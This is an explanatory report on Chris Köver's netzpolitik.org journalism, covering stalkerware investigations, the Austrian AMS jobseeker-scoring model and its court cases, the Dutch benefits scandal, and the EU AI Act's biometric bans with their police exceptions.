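# Chris Köver's reporting on algorithmic discrimination, biometric surveillance and the EU AI Act

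## Who Chris Köver is and what the reporting covers

Chris Köver is a German journalist who writes about surveillance technology, automated decisions and digital violence for netzpolitik.org, a Berlin news site on digital rights. Much of the reporting is about agencies, police forces and companies that use software to score, sort or recognise people, who often have little way of finding out how the software works. Köver also covers the European Union's AI Act, which bans some of these uses and sets conditions for others.

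### From Missy Magazine to netzpolitik.org

Köver has a degree in cultural studies and completed a traineeship at Zeit Online, the website of the weekly *Die Zeit*, between 2006 and 2008. In 2008 Köver co-founded Missy Magazine, a feminist magazine on politics and pop culture. *Praktikumsbericht Missy Magazine*, an intern's account from Freie Universität Berlin, lists four founders: Stefanie Lohaus, Sonja Eismann, Margarita Tsomou and Köver. Other accounts omit Tsomou. According to *Chris Köver*, a speaker profile from European Forum Alpbach, Köver spent eight years at the magazine, including periods as editor-in-chief and managing editor.

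Köver was an editor at the German edition of the technology magazine Wired from 2015 and moved to netzpolitik.org in July 2018. *Die Netzweltverbesserer*, a profile of the site for a journalists' trade magazine, gives Köver's reasons for the move (Peteranderl, 2018). Köver liked the site's position between journalism and activism, called neutral journalists a myth, and said that what counts is how openly journalists deal with their convictions. Köver also described netzpolitik.org's approach as more critical than Wired's, with a focus on finding deficits and an eye to data protection when covering new technology.

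### A newsroom that takes sides

netzpolitik.org began in 2002 as the one-person blog of Markus Beckedahl, an internet activist. It became known nationwide in 2015. Andre Meister, one of its editors, had written two articles about plans by Germany's domestic intelligence service to expand mass surveillance, and had put the original documents online with them. The federal prosecutor general opened an investigation for suspected treason. Journalists, politicians and activists protested, supporters sent more than 100,000 euros within ten days for legal costs, and the investigation ended without a trial.

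Readers' donations pay for the site, which carries no advertising. In 2018 they came to about 30,000 euros a month, according to Peteranderl, and sixteen staff shared ten full-time posts. Donations have grown since. According to the year-end appeal at the top of the site on 4 December 2026, above Vorkul's *Ehemalige Minister für Überwachung verantwortlich* (2026), the campaign had reached 26 percent of its target and was still 351,068 euros short, which implies a target of roughly 475,000 euros for the campaign alone.

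On the site's donation page, *Spenden* (2023), the editors promise factual reporting from a declared standpoint and do not call themselves neutral. They also want readers to become active for civil liberties.

This helps readers in two ways. The editors often publish the documents behind a story, which they get from contacts or through freedom-of-information requests, so readers can check the article against them. They also cover a subject for years. Beckedahl told Peteranderl that reader funding lets the site report on EU laws while they are still being negotiated, whereas most German media wait for the vote.

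The drawbacks lie mostly in what the site chooses to cover. A newsroom that looks for deficits will write little about systems that work tolerably well, so its archive is not a reliable guide to how common failures are. Its choice of voices leans the same way, since *Spenden* lists giving civil society a voice among the site's aims. A reader who wants the best case for a benefits agency's software or a police search tool will usually have to go to the agency. Donations may add to the pressure. In a 2018 survey of more than 3,000 readers, the editors found an audience with activist leanings much like their own, and such readers are unlikely to punish a story for being too hard on the authorities. None of this makes the facts in an article wrong, and a second editor reads each text before publication, but readers will need official documents and independent research for what the site has little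 reason to look for.

### The beats

Köver's emphasis has shifted over the years. European Forum Alpbach gives Köver's job title as "Senior Editor Machine Learning", referring to the technique by which software derives its rules from examples. It also lists digital violence and privacy violations against marginalised groups as subjects. The current author box on netzpolitik.org lists digital policy, surveillance technology, digital violence and youth protection, but no longer mentions machine learning.

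The last of these has become prominent as Germany debates whether to bar children from social media. In a June 2026 podcast, *Na, darfst du denn schon auf TikTok?*, Köver and colleagues Sebastian Meineck and Ingo Dachwitz discussed the age checks that such a ban would require. According to the programme text, platforms do endanger children through addictive design and lax moderation, but it is doubtful that strict age checks are the remedy.

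Köver covered the surveillance of refugees from the start. In 2018 this mainly meant reporting on how the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees and local immigration authorities searched asylum seekers' phones and laptops to establish who they were. Köver told Peteranderl that the subject matters beyond refugees because governments break data-protection taboos first with people who have fewer civil rights, and later extend the practice to others. Köver presented this as a lesson of history, but the profile gives no examples, so it is better read as a hypothesis about how surveillance spreads.

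### The stalkerware research

Since 2019, Köver has reported on stalkerware, software that one person secretly installs on another's phone to read messages, track the phone's location and sometimes switch on the microphone. These articles show Köver's working method better than a profile does.

In that year Cian Heasley, a security researcher in Edinburgh, guessed the web address of an unprotected server where a vendor called Spyapp247 had left material collected by its app: photos of a child, a school report and hundreds of recorded phone calls. Heasley contacted netzpolitik.org. One picture showed the email address the customer had registered with. The newsroom did not write to that address because, as Köver explained in *Spyware company leaves private customer data on the internet*, a warning would have reached the person who had installed the app, quite possibly the perpetrator. It wrote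 to the vendor, who did not answer, and then to the vendor's web host, who took the site offline. PayPal had been processing payments for the vendor's apps against its own terms of use, and blocked the accounts only after netzpolitik.org asked several times for a statement.

Regulators could offer less help. Selling such an app was not in itself illegal in Germany, and an official at Lower Saxony's data protection authority told Köver that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not make manufacturers liable. Under that law, the person using the software, in this case the stalker, is responsible for the data.

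A later, larger investigation won the 2025 data-protection media prize, presented in May 2026. "Vom Partner verwanzt" ("Bugged by a partner"), published in January 2025, deals with mSpy, an app whose makers advertise it to worried parents. The release from the prize-giver BvD, the German association of data protection officers, names Martin Schwarzbeck and Köver as its authors (*DAME 2025 für KI-Podcast, SWR-Doku, drei Schüler und netzpolitik.org*, 2026). The two reporters evaluated data that others had already leaked from the company and found that the people under surveillance were mainly women, watched by their partners.

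That finding was probably based on the leak described in Have I Been Pwned's *mSpy (2024) Data Breach*. Hacktivists published the leak in June 2024. It contains 142 gigabytes of user data and support tickets, 176 gigabytes of attachments and 2.4 million email addresses. Most of the tickets came from customers who wanted help installing the app. The tickets are strong evidence of what those customers intended and how the company's staff responded. They are weaker evidence of how common those intentions were among all customers, because they leave out people who had no trouble or were careful not to explain themselves in writing.

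In spring 2025 Schwarzbeck and Köver went on to report that the newspaper *Leipziger Zeitung* advertised mSpy and earned a commission on each subscription. In November 2026 Schwarzbeck's solo article *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* presented a pilot survey in which 175 specialists from women's shelters and advice centres reported digital violence in about half of their consultations. The headline applies this figure to all violent partners, but people who reach an advice centre are not a representative sample of everyone with a violent partner.

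Shared work of this kind is common at netzpolitik.org, which makes it harder to tell who wrote what. The site's archive page *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver* lists articles without showing co-authors. The list includes solo interviews as well as an analysis of the 2021 coalition agreement that uses "we" in its summary. A byline, an author page or the wording of the text is enough to connect an article with Köver. If all three are missing, the article can be credited only to netzpolitik.org.

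Interviewees' opinions are their own too. In the 2020 article *How security researchers are working to expose stalkerware on your phone*, the security researcher Etienne Maynier tells Köver that the real problem is violence against women and that technology will not solve it. Further down the page, a reader who knew only of women spying on men asks why the article dealt with gender at all. Köver replies that people of all genders become victims of stalking, but that where physical violence is involved, it is mostly directed at women. This opinion is close to Maynier's, but it makes no claim about what technology can or cannot do.

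### How a system comes to discriminate

Beyond stalkerware, much of Köver's reporting covers algorithmic discrimination, where software leaves women, older people or migrants worse off without good reason. Unlike people who use stalkerware, the operators of this software may not intend any harm. The discrimination can arise from the data a system learns from, the rules its designers choose, or the way an organisation uses the result.

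Programs trained on past data reproduce its patterns. *Algorithmenbasierte Diskriminierung* (2022), a policy brief by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions, gives the example of a company that has mostly hired men. A program trained on the company's records will treat being male, or traits associated with being male, as a sign of a promising applicant, even if nobody writes that preference down. Public agencies run the same risk when they use past records to predict how people will fare, as the Austrian employment service did with the AMS algorithm, its model of jobseekers' chances.

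Automated rules can discriminate even without machine learning. AlgorithmWatch cites the example of Clemens Li, whose surname is too short for some online forms. Whoever set the minimum length was probably thinking of typing errors, but it disproportionately affects people from countries where short names are common. Discrimination is harder to spot when it works through a proxy, a permitted piece of information that stands in for a forbidden one. An employer may not reject applicants for their age, but a program that sorts them by years of work experience can identify the older ones almost as well as one that uses age. Deleting a protected characteristic from the data is therefore not enough to prevent discrimination.

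The way a tool is used is the source of discrimination that people most easily overlook, because it lies outside the software. A fairly accurate score does damage when staff treat it as final, when the person concerned cannot contest it, or when an authority applies the tool only to a group that is in no position to object. AlgorithmWatch reports that an online shop refused to let a woman in Hesse buy on account, although she had a good income and, as far as she knew, a clean credit record. An employee of the credit agency guessed on the telephone that the combination of her age and sex had led to the refusal, which the woman had no way to challenge. AlgorithmWatch heard the story through an advice centre, and the explanation is only the employee's guess, so the case proves little about the scoring formula. It does show that a shop can act on a score that neither the customer nor the agency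 employee who answers the telephone can explain.

Experiments provide better evidence because they do not depend on anyone noticing an injury. AlgorithmWatch placed job advertisements on Facebook in Germany without choosing a target group. Facebook showed the one for lorry drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and the one for childcare workers to 6,456 women and 258 men. Facebook's automated delivery, not the advertiser, very probably caused the difference. AlgorithmWatch considers this a legal grey area because German law was written with the employer in mind, and the employer had excluded nobody.

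That law, the General Equal Treatment Act of 2006, had a more basic weakness when AlgorithmWatch examined it in 2022. Only the people affected could sue, and a woman who never saw the lorry driver's job would not know she had grounds to.

### What the AI Act does

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them, whether or not anyone has complained. These duties are stricter for systems that pose greater risks.

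The Act's top tier consists of outright bans, including bans on systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act also bans some uses of remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions for the police. The bans have applied since February 2025, and other parts of the Act follow in stages.

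High-risk systems are the next tier down, and the Act permits them on conditions. They include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, access to social benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. Developers must document how such a system works, examine its training data for bias, and build it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Public bodies must assess its possible effects on fundamental rights before using it and register it in an EU database. On paper, these duties cover data, rules and use, but two provisions weaken them. Developers may treat a system in one of the listed fields as not high-risk if they conclude that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The public also cannot see database entries from policing, migration and border control, which make up much of what Köver writes about.

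A third set of duties concerns transparency. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) must generally label it. Most other software is subject to few or no obligations.

Three institutions made the AI Act, and reports on it are hard to follow without knowing what each wanted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which has the right to propose legislation, presented its draft in April 2021. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of member state governments, each amended the draft and then had to adopt an identical text. These roles are easy to confuse. An early podcast in *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver* has the Parliament's AI Act in its title, but its subject was a non-binding parliamentary resolution.

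The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Their negotiators then met with the Commission in closed compromise talks, known as a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. No public record shows who conceded what in these talks, so journalists depend on leaked drafts and on participants willing to talk. Biometric identification was one of the points on which the Parliament and Council began furthest apart. The Parliament wanted to ban live face recognition in public places altogether, while the governments in the Council wanted to keep it for their police.

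## How public agencies score people, and who is disadvantaged

In October 2018 the Austrian employment service, the AMS, announced that it would use a statistical model to estimate every jobseeker's chances of finding work and ration training and other support accordingly. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of jobseekers had grown from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017 while the budget stagnated. A trial began in November 2018. The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021 but never did. It released enough of the model for outsiders to redo part of the calculation.

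### From a personal record to a score

Synthesis Forschung, a Viennese research company, built the model. Its documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), lists the personal data the model uses: sex, age, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation and the previous four years of work and unemployment. The model also uses the state of the local labour market. Most of the categories are coarse. Age has three bands, citizenship is recorded as Austrian, other EU or non-EU, and every occupation is classed as either production or services. Care duties count only for women, because the AMS had found that they made very little difference to men's prospects.

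The AMS already had these data from jobseekers and the social insurance system. The law also lets it collect data on how employers recruit, but the AMS left those out of the model, as Allhutter and colleagues point out. If employers turn down applicants over 50, the model therefore records this as a fact about people over 50. The model also leaves out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, according to a later judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023).

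The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how likely a yes-or-no outcome is. The statisticians take past cases with known outcomes and look for the weights, one per characteristic, that best fit those outcomes. To score a new person, the software adds up the weights that apply to them and converts the sum, x, into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1+e^-x).

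The AMS wanted two forecasts. The short-term one is the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term one is the chance of at least 180 days within two years. Together they determine the group:

- Group A (high chances): more than 66 percent on the short-term forecast. These people were to get less support, since the AMS expected them to find work without it.
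- Group C (low chances): less than 25 percent on the long-term forecast. The AMS planned to pass them to outside organisations that offer cheaper help, such as personal counselling, and to spend less on their training.
- Group B (medium chances): everyone else, and the group on which the AMS wanted to concentrate its money.

The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people in groups A and C. It exempted jobseekers under 25, who were to keep full support whatever their score.

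The AMS used 96 models in all, because people with gaps in their insurance record needed separate versions and the agency recalculated the score as unemployment went on. Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that the AMS had released two of them by October 2019.

### Two jobseekers who differ only in sex

Holl and colleagues print all the weights for one case, the short-term forecast on the first day of unemployment for people with a complete record. The starting value of 0.10 represents an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age, has a service occupation, lives in a region with a good labour market and has worked at least three quarters of the past four years. He has no care duties, no health impairment and no earlier spell of unemployment. His forecast chance is 52 percent.

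If he has been unemployed once before, for less than six months, and took no course, his score rises by 0.65. Earlier unemployment raises the score, probably because people in seasonal trades regularly lose and find work. A woman with the same record scores 0.14 lower because of her sex. Being between 30 and 49 lowers the score by 0.13, and being 50 or older lowers it by 0.70. Care duties lower a woman's score by 0.15.

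| Jobseeker with one earlier short spell of unemployment | x | p | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.75 | 67.9% | A |
| Man under 30 with care duties | 0.75 | 67.9% | A |
| Woman under 30 | 0.61 | 64.8% | B |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | 0.46 | 61.3% | B |
| Man aged 30 to 49 | 0.62 | 65.0% | B |
| Woman aged 30 to 49 | 0.48 | 61.8% | B |
| Woman aged 50 or over | -0.09 | 47.8% | B |

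(Group B presupposes a long-term chance of at least 25 percent. The short-term formula cannot confirm this, but it is very likely for people with scores like these.)

Sex alone changes the group here, but only because the man is close to the threshold. With these weights, an otherwise identical woman lands in a different group only if the man scores between 66 and about 69 percent. Turning 30 has almost the same effect on his score as being a woman has on hers.

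The change also works in her favour, because the AMS wanted to spend its money on group B. The woman at 64.8 percent therefore has a better prospect of a training place than the man at 67.9 percent. The minus sign in front of "female" caused much of the public anger, but at the upper threshold it brings women more help. A woman could lose her training through a similar deduction only at the lower threshold, where it would move her into group C. The short-term formula is not enough to work out how often that would have happened. The percentages in the table are approximations, because the published regression simplifies the procedure the AMS actually used, which sorted people into cells with identical characteristics.

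### Who ends up in the bottom group

Holl and colleagues also report that, among people with complete records, 39 percent of men and 21 percent of women would have started in group A, while group C would have included 3 percent of men and 5 percent of women. The gap in group A is probably too wide for the sex weight alone to explain, and differences in occupation and work history presumably account for much of it.

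Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS's board, replied to critics that women were underrepresented in group C, Kayser-Bril reports. In the breakdown by sex, women were overrepresented, but that breakdown covers only complete records on the first day. Kopf may have had all jobseekers in mind.

Gaps in a person's record made a much bigger difference than sex. In Vienna, 29 percent of people with fragmented work histories started in group C and none in group A, while only 4 percent of people with complete records nationwide started in C. According to the documentation, fragmented histories include those of people returning to work after a break. Recent immigrants were scored with a separate model because their earlier careers do not appear in Austrian insurance data. After six months, 31 percent of jobseekers the AMS classed as having a migration background were in C.

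Length of unemployment mattered most. Even among people with complete records, group C made up 45 percent of those still unemployed after a year and 65 percent after two. Giving group C less training therefore mainly disadvantages the long-term unemployed and, from their first day of unemployment, people without a continuous Austrian insurance record, many of whom are migrants. The AMS told Austria's equal treatment ombud that a high proportion of refugees fell into group C, but denied breaking anti-discrimination law, arguing that the model did not use ethnic origin. Allhutter and colleagues reply that migration background very probably correlates with ethnic origin.

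### What netzpolitik.org and other critics argued

netzpolitik.org followed the dispute from 2019. In an article of that year, which appears on the site's tag page *Schlagwort: Arbeitsmarktservice*, it reported sharp criticism from researchers and suggested that the case could become an example of how the state should not handle such technology. In August 2020 it reported that the data protection authority had stopped the project and was demanding a basis in law. The summary of the second article describes a system that was supposed to judge jobseekers' chances of training, which is the description the AMS rejected. Another piece, listed under *Schlagwort: Systeem Risico Indicatie*, puts the Austrian sorting of the unemployed next to automated searches for welfare fraud by Dutch municipalities, and asks what happens to civil society when states use such tools against their own people. The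 tag pages give no bylines, so it is not clear whether Köver wrote any of these articles.

The critics' main argument was that the model reproduces existing disadvantage in how help is distributed. In *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (2019), the German legal scholars Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann explain how this happens. Employers treat a group badly, the model, trained on the results, predicts poor chances for the group, the agency spends less on its members, and their chances get worse. Allhutter and colleagues add that the AMS would have updated the model with the resulting data, so each update could lower the scores further.

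Kopf answered that the system only takes this reality into account and "logically it cannot discriminate itself", a claim that the Austrian Academy of Sciences quotes and disputes. The AMS also made a better argument, which Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann take seriously, that an agency that ignores discrimination in the labour market cannot direct extra help to the people who suffer from it. If the AMS had given the most support to those with the lowest scores, the same weights would have worked as compensation. They are harmful because the AMS made its own decision to spend less on group C. The two scholars likewise place responsibility on the people who develop or use an algorithm without questioning it. They still object to the score itself, because it ascribes a group's average prospects to an individual who can hardly contest them.

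The AMS also cited its commitment to spend half of its resources on women as a safeguard. Such a quota could have offset much of the model's effect on them. But according to Allhutter and colleagues, a policy requiring equal funding for men and women had lapsed by early 2020.

The AMS also answered that people would decide. Its training slides for advisers (AMS, 2020) called the score a "second opinion" and left the decision to them, with two exceptions. An AMS rule could fix a person's group, for example for young people, and a later check could overrule the adviser. The advisers' power to change a score was partly the result of bargaining. Employee representatives on the AMS's governing board abstained when it approved the system in September 2019. A trade union spokesman told Gress (2020), in *Digitalisiertes Patriarchat*, that abstaining had allowed them to negotiate improvements, including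 the right to override the score.

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, doubted that advisers would use their power to overrule the score. She told Gress that people tend to believe a computer's assessment and act on it. Her prediction is plausible, because an adviser who overrules the score has to trust a short conversation over a percentage. But advisers without software have biases too. The AMS said that in its experience they rated jobseekers' chances lower than the model did. A lower estimate isn't necessarily less accurate, and Allhutter and colleagues think the advisers may have been cautious.

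### Why accuracy does not settle fairness

The AMS told Gress that its model was right in 85 percent of cases, more than any other algorithm in use at an EU employment service. In the published documentation, 85 percent is the share of people in group C for whom the forecast came true, among those with complete records on their first day of unemployment. For group A, the share is 80 percent. There is no figure for group B, which held nearly two thirds of these cases. The AMS had deliberately set the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in group B.

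Group A would have contained about 141,000 of the 440,000 cases. Even with a hit rate of 80 percent, in some 28,000 of these cases the person did not find 90 days' work. These people would have received less support because the model had wrongly predicted that they could manage alone.

Errors can also affect one group of people more than another when the hit rate is the same for both. In group A, which received less support, the hit rate was 80 percent for both men and women. But the model put 39 percent of men in that group and only 21 percent of women, so it wrongly placed about 8 in every 100 men there, compared with about 4 in every 100 women.

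An independent test found the opposite imbalance. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the version for young adults from its published weights. They applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, reserving 30 percent of them for the evaluation. The model misclassified about a third. Only half of those it placed in the high-chance group found enough work, compared with 73 percent in the AMS's documentation. Women in the sample did find work more often than men, but the model exaggerated the difference. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly given a high chance was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men.

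This is a small sample from one city, and the AMS had exempted under-25s from losing support, so the result cannot represent the system as a whole. But it shows that a critic who looks only at the sign in front of "female" can get the direction of the harm wrong. Achterhold and colleagues also tried several methods of evening out the errors between the sexes. Most made the forecasts fairer and reduced accuracy only modestly, although correcting the AMS model's own output lowered its hit rate in the high-chance group from 50 to 38 percent.

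The objection about group C would hold even if the forecasts were more accurate. If the AMS withholds training from someone with a low score and that person stays unemployed, the forecast counts as correct. The Austrian Ombudsman Board reasoned that if the model had correctly predicted who would fail to find work, the AMS's support had not improved those people's chances.

The model estimates how likely people are to find work, but the AMS needed to know how much a course would improve their chances. A woman with a 20 percent chance may gain more from training than a man with a 60 percent chance, or she may gain nothing. The AMS relied on its experience with earlier programmes to judge this, and no hit rate can show whether that experience was sound.

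### Five years in court

In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the law described the agency's tasks only in general terms, and that profiling people produces new information about them, which a statute must expressly allow. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but nobody outside the agency could enforce these guidelines, and some advisers might simply adopt the score.

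The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that the law on the employment service provided a sufficient basis for the system, and that the score added no new information because it was calculated from data advisers could already use. The court also held that Article 22 did not apply because the guidelines left the decision to advisers. It considered whether advisers would in fact copy the score to be outside the case. netzpolitik.org reported that the system could now start nationwide in the spring, in an article listed under *Schlagwort: Automated Decisionmaking*.

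It did not start. The authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's decision as unlawful in substance. The Federal Administrative Court then had to re-examine the case, this time focusing on the advisers' actual role. On 1 September 2025 it ruled for the AMS again. It found that advisers always spoke to jobseekers before assessing their chances, had the training to judge for themselves and could correct the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

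The AMS had already deleted everything in autumn 2020, because the ban also covered storing the data. It lost development work worth about 2.5 million euros, as Kopf complained in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf saw the ruling as confirmation that the AMS had acted lawfully, but he ruled out reviving the algorithm because too much time had passed and one would probably use AI today. The summary in Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) is therefore misleading when it says the decision supports the tool's "continued use".

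The ruling settles less than Kopf suggests. It means data protection law allowed the AMS to calculate such scores as long as advisers really made the decisions. But the court based its view of those advisers on a system that never ran nationwide, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done when many job seekers were waiting.

The case was not about discrimination, and the ruling leaves that question open. The argument that won the case might not have helped the AMS against a discrimination claim. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril in 2019 that the model probably violated the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, and that the advisers' discretion "would be no defense". A claimant would still have had to show a disadvantage, which would have been hard for a woman whom the model had moved from A to B.

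### The Dutch benefits scandal and the algorithm register

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back, which drove many families into debt. For part of that time, it used a risk model to choose whom to check, and not having Dutch citizenship counted as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

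Both agencies scored people on characteristics they could not change. In Austria, a low score would have meant less training, while in the Netherlands a high score could set off an investigation, after which officials treated small mistakes as fraud. Much of the damage came from these harsh rules and from officials who did not believe the parents, so a more accurate model would have prevented only part of it. The Dutch families also had no formula to examine, whereas Austrian critics could dispute the weights before the system went into general use.

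The Netherlands responded with a new supervisory body for algorithms and a public register in which authorities describe the systems they use. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, netzpolitik.org reported on both and recommended them as a model for improving it. The article is listed under *Verordnung für Künstliche Intelligenz* and again has no byline.

A register addresses the first difficulty people face, not knowing that a system exists. The AMS case suggests that this is not enough to explain an individual decision. Austrian jobseekers could have learned that the model existed, which data it used and even some of the weights, and still not have known whether an adviser had refused them a course because of their score. Only the agency, or a supervisor with access to its files, can find that out by comparing the scores with the decisions.

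## The AI Act's biometric bans and their exceptions for police

In October 2021 Köver and Alexander Fanta, then netzpolitik.org's Brussels correspondent, interviewed Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska about a vote in the European Parliament. Both guests worked for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-liberties groups that was campaigning for a ban on face recognition and similar surveillance in public places. The interview appeared as a podcast episode, *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Fanta, Köver and Dinges.

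The Parliament had voted by 377 to 248 for a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. The AI Act was a separate text and still a Commission draft. Serafin Dinges, who presented the episode, blurred this distinction by announcing that it was about "the so-called AI Act". Fanta explained that the resolution had no legal effect but would probably shape later decisions. A few months earlier, Fanta added, the Parliament had only managed to call for a moratorium on face recognition in public.

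Chander called the vote a test of how far the Parliament would let the state go with invasive technology. Jakubowska credited a campaign by 62,000 people and 65 organisations, and welcomed the idea that authorities should have to prove a system harmless before using it. Köver pointed out that biometric surveillance covers more than faces. When Jakubowska criticised publicly funded research on lie detectors, Köver asked whether these were meant for border control. Jakubowska said they were, and that they had no scientific basis and would be wrong even if they had one, because migrants need procedures they can understand and contest. Köver thought the project was a useful example because so many of the dystopian cases in the debate came from the United States.

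Chander described Dutch predictive policing systems that used school absences, single motherhood and local crime records to pick out teenagers as possible future offenders. Areas with more police have more arrests, so the crime records partly measure where officers patrol.

Jakubowska said in the episode that surveillance in Germany was identifying people by their faces as they went in and out of gay bars, but she gave no source. The episode also includes no police officer or government official to present the other side.

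### The ban in the Commission's draft

The April 2021 draft already banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. A presentation of the draft published by the Council of the EU lists four prohibited practices and calls the bans on all of them absolute except the one on real-time identification.

Under the draft, police could use it to look for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects. The last purpose was very broad, covering all 32 types of offence on the European arrest warrant list, including fraud and forgery, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

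Jakubowska complained in the podcast that the Commission had drafted the AI rules as if they were product-safety rules, and that parts of the draft might weaken existing rights. Chander blamed much of this on lobbying by technology companies. In the final negotiations, though, the strongest pressure over police powers came from governments.

### What governments asked for in December 2023

netzpolitik.org published a list of changes that the Council had put forward in the last round of the trilogue. The byline on the accompanying article is Maximilian Henning's, not Köver's. As Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, explains, the negotiators had settled the rules for large general-purpose models at their first meeting and then turned to bans and exceptions for the security authorities. Citing Euractiv, Henning reports that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators,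 apparently backed the governments for a time. The other, Brando Benifei, opposed them, and the Parliament's side eventually answered with a list of its own.

The document mixes the Council's demands with passages the negotiators had already agreed on, and it was not a "final deal", despite its heading. The table compares the main demands with the Parliament's position of June 2023 and the law as adopted.

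| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's list, December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Police may use it for three purposes, including the search for people in connection with 19 types of offence | Police may use it for three purposes, including the search for suspects in 16 types of offence |
| Retrospective identification | Banned unless a court authorises it beforehand for a serious crime that has already happened | High-risk: allowed, but users must notify the supervisors | High-risk: searches for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours; exempt when first identifying a suspect |
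| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Banned, except for approved therapies with consent | Banned unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Banned, with an exemption for labelling lawfully acquired data and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned only in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | As the Council wanted |
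| Predictive policing | Banned if it relies on profiling, personality traits or past offences | Banned only as the sole reason for investigating someone, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human check | Banned if a person's risk score rests solely on profiling or personality traits |

The governments won outright on emotion recognition. Police and border guards may use it, although the Act classes it as high-risk.

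The word "solely" limits the Act's ban on predictive policing. In the Austrian AMS case, the agency relied on the same word in data-protection law to defend its scores, arguing that advisers made the final decision. A police force can similarly argue that its officers also consider other facts. But the Act requires those facts to be objective, verifiable and directly linked to a crime, so an officer's agreement with the score is not enough.

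The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits is harder to judge. The Council wanted to let police sort people by religion or political opinion when the trait was connected with a crime. According to the first accounts of the deal, which Henning passed on, the Parliament had prevailed. The Council's exception disappeared, but the European Union's *Article 5* (2024) exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this could give police much of what the Council had asked for. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, since its example is sorting pictures by hair or eye colour.

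The early accounts also overstated the limits on retrospective identification. They described it as restricted to people already convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but the final text requires only a criminal offence, of any gravity. An article listed without a byline on netzpolitik.org's tag page *Remote Biometric Identification* reported that later changes to the rules on biometric surveillance had angered members of the Parliament who had fought for limits.

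The exemption for first identifying a suspect weakens the rule further. If a shop camera films an unknown thief, police can compare the picture with a database without authorisation under the AI Act, as long as objective facts link the person in the picture to the theft. Identifying an unknown suspect is probably one of the most common reasons for such a search. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

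Much therefore depends on whether a search counts as live or retrospective. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a real-time system captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people live, while a retrospective system works from earlier recordings. The Act counts a search with a short delay as real-time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds, but it does not set a limit in minutes.

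### How the exception for real-time identification works

The AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometrics has exceptions, which police can use only under several conditions. Headlines such as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* leave out these exceptions.

Police may use the exceptions only in countries with a law that allows it. Each member state may allow all, some or none of the exceptions. Its law must set out how police apply for permission and who supervises them, and the government must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of their adoption.

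The use must then be strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in the Act's second annex.

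In the final Act, *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* also requires, for the third purpose, that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list of offences includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, trafficking in drugs or weapons, environmental crime and membership of a criminal organisation involved in such offences. The Council's list had also contained computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

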